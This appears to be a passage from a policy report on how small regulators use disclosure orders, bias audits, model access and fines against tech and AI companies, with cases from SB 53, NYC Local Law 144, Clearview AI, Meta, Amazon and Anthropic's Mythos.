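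SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than US$500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise them for not following it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The public cannot get the incident reports through a records request, which protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from checking the reports.

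A company could challenge SB 53 as compelled speech by arguing that "catastrophic risk" is as contested an idea as disinformation. California could answer that the law requires developers to disclose which tests they ran and what they do with the results. California seems to have the better argument on the model and incident reports. Its argument is weaker for the framework, where a developer has to explain which risks it considers acceptable.

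California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. SB 53 does not charge developers a fee to fund staff who can evaluate the reports. New York is creating a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services and will fund it with a levy on large developers. These developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

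The levy is the more promising model for a small regulator. If ten developers split the cost of a US$5 million office equally, each would pay US$500,000, or 0.1% of the law's minimum revenue threshold. The office could hire several engineers without asking the legislature for money each year. But it would depend on a few companies for its budget, and Congress could pre-empt all of these laws.

### Whether the reports have exposed or prevented harm

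Disclosure has exposed some failures. By questioning the company, eSafety learned that Twitter's proactive detection rate for child abuse material fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after it changed hands in October 2022. After eSafety published its report, X said that its answer about livestreams had been wrong because of an "inadvertent error", and sent a new one. eSafety does not verify companies' answers before publishing them, so the reaction to publication is one of the few checks on their accuracy.

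There is less evidence that disclosure orders prevent harm. In July 2024 eSafety ordered eight services to report on child abuse every six months for two years. The Week's *Big tech companies are still failing to tackle child abuse material online* (2026) reports that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, cut its response time from 90 minutes to 11 and that Microsoft expanded detection in Outlook. These look like real improvements, and repeated questions may have helped. But according to eSafety's 2022 report, Snap was then responding to user reports within four minutes. The two figures may measure different things, in which case nobody outside the company can tell whether Snap is faster than it was in 2022.

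Other failures have continued despite repeated publicity. eSafety reported in October 2023 that Google did not use language analysis to catch sexual extortion on several of its services. A July 2026 report found that Google, Apple, Meta and others still had significant gaps, including in language analysis (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*). Between those two reports, eSafety wrote in *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* that Google and Apple had not told it how many trust and safety staff they had.

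The notices to AI companion companies seem to have had quicker results. Nomi and Chub AI admitted that they had no trust and safety staff. Chub AI then blocked Australian users, and Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat from its version for under-18s. eSafety counts these changes as positive developments after its notices.

eSafety probably can't take all the credit. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States over the deaths of young users, and it announced limits on teenagers' chats there within two weeks of the Australian notice. Australia was also about to bring in codes requiring chatbots to keep sexual content from children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The notice may have mattered more to Chub AI, a small company with little to lose by leaving. Few children benefited directly from its departure, though. In eSafety's survey 0.4% of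 Australians aged 10 to 17 had ever used Chub AI, or about 10,000 people, against 5% for Character.AI.

Disclosures are also easy to misinterpret, as the companion figures show. Character.AI recorded 1,527 confirmed user reports about child exploitation in three months, while Nomi recorded two. Nomi has far fewer users, but it also had no moderators, so its low number could mean either that the service is safe or that exploitation went undetected.

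In the United States, the best-known attempt to use SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Without the published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's conduct with. But the dispute gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since SB 53 holds them to what they publish.

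In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was undressing women in pictures. Users and journalists discovered this because the pictures were on X. None of these reports would have helped the women much. A summary of Grok's training data would not have revealed the problem, and a report on its filters would have helped only if xAI had tested them honestly.

Julie Inman Grant has used disclosure orders as much as any regulator, but she also wants powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She called for them in a statement marking her ten years as eSafety Commissioner, arguing that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

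## Audit orders and access to systems

Inman Grant wants independent audits, which check a company's account of its system against the system itself. An audit order is the most demanding kind of order for a small office, because the office has to know what to test, get access to it and defend the results against the company's experts.

### What an audit involves

Suppose the hypothetical privacy commissioner from section 1 has ordered a provider to stop its generator from making sexual images of a resident. An audit to check whether the provider obeyed takes six steps.

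1. Choose a claim to test. Nobody can test "the generator is safe", but a tester can check whether it produces a sexual image of this woman in fewer than 1% of attempts.
2. Get access. An ordinary account may be enough, or the commissioner may need the provider's logs.
3. Design the test. The prompts should include misspellings of her name and uploaded photographs, since a crude filter would miss those.
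4. Run it, recording every prompt, image, date and model version.
5. Interpret the result. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all come out clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 clean attempts are good evidence of a lower rate, but only for prompts like the ones in the test.
6. Turn the result into evidence. Somebody has to explain the method under cross-examination and show that nobody has altered the records.

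A breach is much easier to prove than compliance. If the order bans the images outright, one image is enough to prove a breach, but 300 attempts that produce none prove only that failures are rare.

A small regulator can hire a university or a testing firm to design and run the test, analyse the results and appear in court as a witness. But the commissioner has to choose which claim to test, because that depends on what the law prohibits, and decide whether the result amounts to a breach. Only she has the legal power to demand access. Someone in her office also needs to know enough to recognise a bad report, or the contractor is in effect making the decision.

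### Who tests, and with what access

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as a customer would | How often it fails for other people |
| Special interface | Send thousands of prompts, choose the model version or switch off filters | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Model internals | Examine the weights, or retrain a copy to look for hidden abilities | What real users did with it |
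| Company records | Read logs, earlier test results and staff messages | Anything the company did not record |

More technical access does not always improve an audit. To find out whether a hiring tool favours men, an auditor mainly needs the records of which applicants it selected, and the model's weights would add little.

A company that audits itself can use every kind of access, but it has an interest in the result. An auditor it hires gets whatever access the company arranges. A regulator gets what the law provides or what it can negotiate. Laws that require audits are often vague about access. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, New York City's rules for audits of hiring software largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

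### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 applies to automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores CVs or video interviews. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP, has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

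The audit compares how the tool treats different groups by sex and race. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members that the tool advances. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The impact ratio is then

impact ratio = the group's rate / the highest group's rate

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

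Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. Other laws prohibit discrimination, but this one relies on embarrassing employers with bad results and on applicants avoiding them, which applicants who need a job may not feel free to do.

The law puts its duties on employers, who are easier for a city to reach than the distant vendors that most of them lease their software from. But employers and their auditors typically cannot directly access the vendor's code or training data.

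### Why a missing audit proves little

Five months after enforcement began, 155 students posed as job seekers for the study *Null Compliance* (2024) and searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Researchers studying New York City's Local Law 144 could not say how many of the employers that had posted no bias audit were breaking the law. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software but have different duties. An employer that gives the tool's score no more weight than other factors needs no audit, and outsiders can't check how the score is used. The researchers called this "null compliance",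 meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful.

Other explanations were possible. Some employers may have had no such tool, or may never have heard of the law. Others may have sent their notices by email or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Some may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and decided not to publish it.

An employer in that last group has a strong motive to publish nothing, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a bad ratio on its website against it. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if one tool counts as one violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. In the inequality from section 1, *c* includes every discrimination claim the audit might lead to, and *p* is close to zero if nobody investigates.

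One partial remedy would be to require every large employer to tell the city whether it uses a covered tool. A wrong "no" would then be a false statement, which an investigator could check against the employer's contracts and emails. Employers could still dispute what counts as a covered tool.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two states that have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows parts of New York's framework but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of audits. Illinois's approach gives a regulator a better basis for enforcement because the discrimination itself is the violation. But the regulator still has to find the discrimination,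 and without compulsory audits it starts with less information.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find under New York City's Local Law 144 up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had posted new audits at the same web address as old ones, so the earlier results disappeared.

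Some audits revealed little about how the tools performed. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few real applicants for meaningful statistics. One auditor used a random number generator to create the applicants' scores, so the results reflected the generator more than the hiring tool. Such cases were uncommon, and three-quarters of the reports used real applicants. But an auditor may pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of HireVue's interview software that probably share some results.

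Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, 50 additional applicants of unknown sex could change the result. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the women's impact ratio would be 0.53 in the first case and 1 in the second, where women would have the highest selection rate.

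Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that gave enough information for this calculation. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The reported results can look reassuring or alarming, depending on whether one counts impact ratios or audits. In the *Null Compliance* sample, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger sample, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit may contain dozens of ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. An employer and a claimant's lawyer can therefore each quote a figure that supports their case.

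Auditors have also noticed the law's weaknesses. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists unreliable data and the choice of metrics among the problems encountered in building software to automate these audits.

### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review in December 2025 of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

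These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. But the sample probably made employers look more compliant than they are. The 32 companies were chosen because researchers had already found their audits online, so the sample left out employers that had published nothing.

The violations involved matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer had posted the results. A trained official with a checklist could catch many of them without being an AI engineer. The department had a workbook for such reviews and an arrangement to get advice from the city's technology office, but its staff used neither when deciding whether companies had complied.

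The department's commissioner at the time had already told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had received few complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by phoning the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

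Even a perfect helpline would miss most violations, because rejected applicants seldom know how much weight the employer gave to a tool's score.

People disagree about whether the department could have looked for violations itself. *Null Compliance* described the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff thought the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading fits the facts better, since the department had reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

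The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding other violations, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had flagged. It said that limited resources kept it mostly to handling complaints, and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The claim about non-compliance is a weak defence because the department had found only one problem where other reviewers found 17.

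### What the city has done since

The city has since given the department more of the resources it lacked. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. He set out a plan to enforce existing laws against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

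There is little public sign that this has reached Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt were still warning employers not to assume they were safe because enforcement was quiet, and wrote that the department might still carry out the Comptroller's recommendations.

The new division has been busy with other work. It helped recover money from DoorDash for food delivery workers (Law360, *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*). The total was $131.5 million (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026), about 240 times the most an employer could be fined in a year for one continuing violation of Local Law 144. A commissioner with only a few data analysts could reasonably assign them to the wage case, and the hiring law will tend to get lower priority every year.

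### Regulators that did the work themselves

Ireland's data protection office audited Facebook in late 2011, when it had only about twenty staff. An Austrian student, Max Schrems, and his campaign group had filed a series of complaints about the company. The office spent about three months on the audit, including visits to Facebook's Dublin headquarters, and a technical expert from University College Dublin helped examine the site. After a follow-up review in 2012, Facebook agreed to switch off its facial recognition feature for users in the EU.

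Judged by what the company changed, the three months' work was worthwhile, although Schrems thought the office had been too lenient on his other complaints. The office had an advantage that few small regulators share, because the company's European headquarters was about an hour away and had staff who could answer questions. The main drawback was probably the other work that the twenty-person office put aside during those months.

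A regulator can test a chatbot without an on-site inspection. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority asked four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for voting advice on behalf of invented voters. In 56% of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the voter's views. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

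Tests like this are cheap: if each answer cost one cent, 20,000 would cost $200, so nearly all the expense is staff time spent designing the test and checking the results. The Dutch authority also chose a question it could answer well from outside, since it only needed to compare each chatbot's advice with the views it had typed in. The answers could not have shown it why the chatbots favoured those parties or how many real voters had asked for advice.

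### Access to Anthropic's Mythos

Some models aren't on public sale, so a regulator can't test them without the developer's help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has released its Mythos models only to a limited number of approved organisations because of the models' hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported just before 2 August 2026 that the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The European Commission promised a blueprint for how such access should work.

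On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026). ENISA had begun testing the model, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported, and was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiation, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a three-month delay. BDM probably counts from the preview version in April, and Euronews from Mythos 5 in June.

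ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its access does not mean that the AI Office has any.

The EU's regulator did not get access quickly, even though the EU has about 450 million people and Anthropic wants to sell to them. One explanation is that the AI Office had no legal power to demand access until 2 August. ENISA got access 39 days later, but the reports describe a negotiation rather than a legal demand, so it is unclear whether the new power made any difference. The EU's size may also have helped eventually, and a province that made the same request might still have no reply.

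Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to be slow. Each new group of testers increases the risk that a model that is good at hacking will reach the wrong people, and a privacy office with five investigators would struggle to protect it. The developer could reduce this risk by letting inspectors use the model under supervision on the developer's computers, but it could then watch what they tested. A small regulator may do better to rely on a government that already has access, or on several governments that test together.

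Restricted access matters little for a public product like the image generator in section 1, but it is a serious obstacle when a regulator needs to know what a model could do before its release or how a company uses it internally.

### Who should pay the auditor

A small regulator that can't test systems itself can require companies to hire an auditor who can. The company pays, so the regulator's budget doesn't limit the number of audits. An auditor that checks twenty hiring tools a year gets better at it, while a city official who sees two may not. Companies may also be more willing to open their records to a contractor who has signed a confidentiality agreement than to a public body. Financial auditing has long worked roughly this way.

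One objection to these audits is that the auditor depends on the company it is judging. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for unfavorable findings would lose clients. It could avoid this without falsifying anything by choosing the period, pooled data or job categories that make the results look best.

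The New York audits give this worry some support. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors, and three of them produced 56% of the reports. Almost every employer with reports for both 2023 and 2024 kept the same auditor. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

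But more than half of the audits included an impact ratio below 0.8, which a fully captured auditor would have tried to avoid. Employers can also have an innocent reason to stay with one auditor, since a new one has to learn the system from scratch. And they may not publish their worst audits, which would make the public record look too good even if every auditor were honest.

Better evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment there, published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one pollutant, but 59% did. For a second group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to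 falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

A city could copy this for hiring tools by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could return to the same chimney. To repeat a bias audit, the department would need the applicants' data and the version of the tool that scored them, so the law would have to require employers to keep both. The work would still be manageable. Repeating one in ten of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, at 40 hours each, would take an analyst fewer than 200 hours.

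## Fines, and whether they are paid

Once a regulator has proved a breach, by audit or otherwise, it usually turns to a fine. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*d* × *F* × *k* > *G*

where *d* is the chance that the regulator penalises the violation, *F* is the fine, *k* is the chance that it collects the fine, and *G* is what the company gains from the violation. In the inequality from section 1, *d* × *k* is *p*, and *G* is mostly *c*, the cost of obeying.

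### A large fine that deters nothing

Suppose a foreign company makes €2 million by scraping photographs of a small country's residents. The regulator fines half of the companies that do this, which would be an excellent record, and the fine is €20 million. But the company has no money in the country, and the regulator has a 1% chance of collecting. The expected cost of scraping is 0.5 × €20 million × 0.01 = €100,000, so the company carries on. The fine would have to exceed €400 million to make scraping unprofitable, and a company that size couldn't pay it.

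If a competitor makes the same €2 million but has a local bank account, *k* is 0.9, and a fine of only €5 million has an expected cost of €2.25 million, which is just enough to deter it. But if the competitor can delay payment for four years by appealing, and money earns 5% a year, that €2.25 million is worth about €1.85 million today, so scraping is profitable again.

Legislators can raise *F* by changing a number in a statute. Raising *d* takes staff, and *k* depends largely on where the company keeps its money.

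### Why foreign courts won't collect

A Greek regulator would need an American court to seize a bank account in New York. In 1825, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and that is still the general rule in the United States and many other countries. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the same court held that the rule covers judgments that punish an offence against the public, but not those that compensate an injured person. Most US states, including New York, have since adopted a model law on recognising foreign money judgments, but it doesn't cover fines or taxes.

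The main argument for the rule against collecting foreign fines is that a fine is an act of government. A US court that collected a Greek privacy fine would find it harder to turn away a government that had fined a newspaper for criticising it. Courts could sort good fines from bad ones, since they already refuse foreign judgments that offend local public policy. But judges would then have to assess other governments' laws one by one, and most would rather leave that to diplomats.

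Governments can agree to enforce each other's regulatory penalties, as Australia and New Zealand have done for many penalties since 2013. The EU has no such agreement with the United States, and the main international convention on foreign judgments, signed at The Hague in 2019, excludes administrative matters. Guido Scorza of Italy's data protection authority called the existing international tools "completely useless", according to the IAPP.

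Without an agreement to enforce its fines abroad, a regulator can collect only from assets in its own country, such as a local bank account. If local advertisers owe the company money, a court can often order them to pay the state instead. If a developer gives away its model's weights and sells nothing in the country, the regulator has neither option.

Compensation claims can succeed where fines fail, particularly in the company's home country. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that gave people in Clearview AI's database 23% of the company, a stake then worth an estimated $52 million. They had sued in a court that Clearview couldn't ignore. A European compensation judgment would probably be easier to enforce in New York than a European fine, although Clearview could still argue that the European court had no jurisdiction over it.

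### Clearview's European fines

Clearview has no known offices or assets in the EU. Privacy International and its allies began their *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* in May 2021 with complaints to regulators in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. The Netherlands later opened its own investigation. Four EU countries fined the company.

| Regulator | Date of decision | Fine | Orders |
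|---|---|---:|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data, appoint an EU representative |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data, answer the complainant's request |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete the data, within two months |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | None (a penalty for ignoring the October order) |
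| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with further penalties for disobeying |

These fines add up to €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia. Solomon puts the total at roughly €100 million and lists Austria among the countries that fined Clearview, but Privacy International records that Austria found the company's conduct illegal without fining it.

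Clearview may not have been able to pay. CPO Magazine cites rough estimates that put its revenue at $1 million to $5 million a year. Even at the top of that range, the EU fines come to about 20 years of revenue. The first €20 million was probably more than Clearview could afford, so the later fines would have added little to the threat even if *k* had been high.

France got furthest with the procedure. Its regulator, the CNIL, first ordered Clearview to stop in late 2021 and got no reply. In September 2022 somebody signed for a letter summoning the company to a hearing, but nobody represented it there, according to the CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022* (2022). The CNIL then imposed the €20 million fine and set a deadline for obeying its order. The penalty after the deadline was €100,000 a day, as IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro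 fine against Clearview AI* reports. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, according to *Facial recognition* (2023), a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators.

The €5.2 million penalty equals 52 days at €100,000 a day. If the CNIL had kept charging that rate until December 2026, it would have added more than €130 million, and Clearview probably wouldn't have paid any of that either.

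Greece's data protection authority fined Clearview AI 20 million euros in 2022 (EDPB, *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022), but had trouble even delivering the decision. It sent the papers through the Greek foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, which reported in September 2024, more than two years after the fine, that no Clearview representative had come to collect them. The regulator told Solomon that it couldn't register the fine for collection because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe.

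Italy tried going through its New York consulate and got no reply. In 2024 its state lawyers advised the regulator to hire an American law firm. By April 2025 Scorza was working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to officially notify Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. He hoped an American judge could then order the company to cooperate, which seems optimistic. Official notice would remove one of Clearview's excuses, but the judge would still be dealing with a foreign government's fine.

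The orders were no more effective than the fines. In its 2024 decision, the Dutch regulator found that Clearview had knowingly continued despite sanctions from other EU countries, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). By the company's own count, its database grew from more than 10 billion pictures in the early years of these cases to more than 60 billion by October 2025. Clearview claimed to have deleted certain data in a separate German case, so it may be willing to remove a few records when somebody identifies them.

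### Britain and Austria in late 2026

Clearview has ignored the EU regulators but fought the British one. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined the company £7.5 million, less than half the £17 million it had proposed, and ordered Clearview to delete UK residents' data.

A tribunal cancelled both in October 2023. It accepted that UK data protection law could reach a company abroad, but held that the law did not cover Clearview's activities (11KBW, *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*). In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal mostly sided with the regulator. It decided that working for foreign police and government agencies did not exempt Clearview from UK law (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

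The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to that ruling on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the judges must consider whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK. Privacy International argues that the appeal must fail if it does. If only Clearview's customers do the monitoring, the court must decide whether Clearview's work is closely enough related to theirs, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the law's scope.

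No judgment had appeared by early December. Even if Clearview loses, the case returns to the first tribunal, which has yet to consider whether the company broke the law. So four and a half years after the fine, the two sides are still arguing about jurisdiction, and the regulator hasn't reached the stage of collecting it.

Clearview has spent a lot to contest its fine, even though it could probably leave it unpaid. Crane (2026) reports in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* that each side had three barristers at the appeal. Clearview's main concern is probably the deletion order, which it says could end its business.

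In October 2025 noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. EU privacy law allows countries to create criminal penalties as well as fines, and Austria has done so for some violations. Managers could face prison, and prosecutors can use procedures that work across the EU. But a complaint is only a request to prosecute, and there is no public sign that the prosecutors have brought charges.

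There is also no public sign that Clearview has paid any of the EU fines since Solomon's investigation, including the Italian fine, which is almost five years old.

### Companies with something to lose

Meta, Amazon and Google are in a different position because they earn money in the places that fine them and expect to keep earning it.

| Case | Sum | Delay | Change in conduct |
|---|---:|---|---|
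| Nigeria's consumer regulator and Meta | $220 million | 38 months of investigation, then 9 months to a tribunal ruling | Little public evidence |
| Nigeria's data protection regulator and Meta | $32.8 million | 8 months from fine to settlement | Little public evidence |
| Luxembourg and Amazon | €746 million | 44 months from fine to first court ruling | A court suspended the order to change |
| Ireland and WhatsApp | €225 million | Still in court years after the 2021 fine | A fuller privacy policy within three months |
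| Texas and Meta | $1.4 billion | 29 months from lawsuit to settlement | Feature already withdrawn |
| Texas and Google | $1.375 billion | About 40 months from first lawsuit to settlement | None, according to Google |

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission fined Meta in July 2024 over WhatsApp's privacy policy, which the commission said treated Nigerians worse than Europeans. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 and gave Meta 60 days to pay. The country's data protection regulator had separately fined Meta, and in October 2025 the two told a court that they had settled. These cases show that Meta was willing to hire lawyers and negotiate in Nigeria, unlike Clearview, which would not collect its post from the Greek consulate. However, the tribunal's order and the settlement don't prove that the full sums reached the treasury.

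The $220 million penalty was about 12 hours of Meta's 2024 revenue. It was very large for Nigeria, but would have mattered to Meta mainly as a precedent.

Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, fined Amazon in July 2021 for targeting advertisements without valid consent. A court upheld the fine only in March 2025, and the penalty remained suspended while Amazon could appeal, even though Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg and collection ought to be easy. The regulator had also threatened to charge €746,000 a day if Amazon didn't change its practices. In December 2021 a judge suspended that threat because the order wasn't clear enough about what Amazon had to do, so the drafting may have mattered more for a small regulator than the size of the fine.

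Ireland has the widest gap between fines imposed and fines collected. In 2024, the Irish Independent found that the country's Data Protection Commission had collected only a small fraction of the fines it had imposed over the previous five years, according to the IAPP. By the start of 2026, the commission had imposed about €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%.

That 0.5% has a different cause from Clearview's similar record. Under Irish law, the commission can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and companies appeal the large ones. Meta and TikTok have plenty of money in Ireland, so the commission will probably collect whatever survives the appeals. In the deterrence condition, *k* is fairly high but the payment comes late. If a company owes no interest on a fine of €1.2 billion, like the one Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, delaying payment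 for five years is worth about €260 million to it at 5% interest.

Companies sometimes change their conduct long before they pay. WhatsApp rewrote its European privacy policy in November 2021, about three months after it was fined in Ireland and while it was still appealing. The company added detail about how it used people's data but said it was not changing that use. This was closer to compliance in form than in substance, though the main complaint had been that WhatsApp told people too little.

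### How Texas paid its lawyers

The Texas attorney general's office is large for a small regulator, but the companies it faced had far more lawyers. It sued Meta in February 2022 because Facebook had scanned faces in users' photographs without proper consent. The state's biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so Meta, with millions of users, could have owed tens of billions of dollars. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. Google settled in May 2025 over location tracking, private browsing and biometric data.

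These settlements had the best collection results of any case here. By agreeing to pay, the companies gave up the kind of appeals that have delayed the Irish and Luxembourg fines. But the settlements did little to change the companies' conduct. Facebook had announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system, three months before Texas sued and after paying $650 million to settle a private case in Illinois. Google said that its settlement required no new product changes. The payments may still discourage future violations by these companies or by others that use biometric data to train AI systems.

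Texas hired private law firms on contingency, so they were paid from what the state recovered. State law bases the fee on hours worked, allows the state to apply a multiplier, and caps the fee at a share of the recovery. An office with five investigators could in theory fight Meta this way without adding staff.

Paying outside lawyers a share of the money recovered works only for some cases. Suppose a law firm expects to spend $20 million on a lawsuit, has a 50% chance of winning and would get 10% of the money. It breaks even only if a win brings in $400 million (0.5 × 0.1 × $400 million = $20 million). No firm would take a case on those terms under British Columbia's C$100,000 cap, or against a company that can't pay. The lawyers' fee also depends on the money recovered, not on changes in the company's conduct, so they may prefer a large settlement about an old feature to a small one that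 fixes a current feature. A state can reduce this problem by keeping control of whether to settle.

### What an unpaid fine can still do

Greek officials knew they were unlikely to collect a fine. They considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine to show how seriously they took the violations. "It's the strategy of name and shame," one told Solomon.

An unpaid fine can still deter a company's customers, whom regulators can reach more easily. The Dutch regulator warned companies that work with Clearview of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). For a Dutch company with a Dutch bank account, *k* is close to 1, so even a modest fine could outweigh the value of a face search. Sweden had already fined a Clearview user. In early 2021 its privacy regulator found that the police had used Clearview illegally and fined them 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000 (Fortune, 2021).

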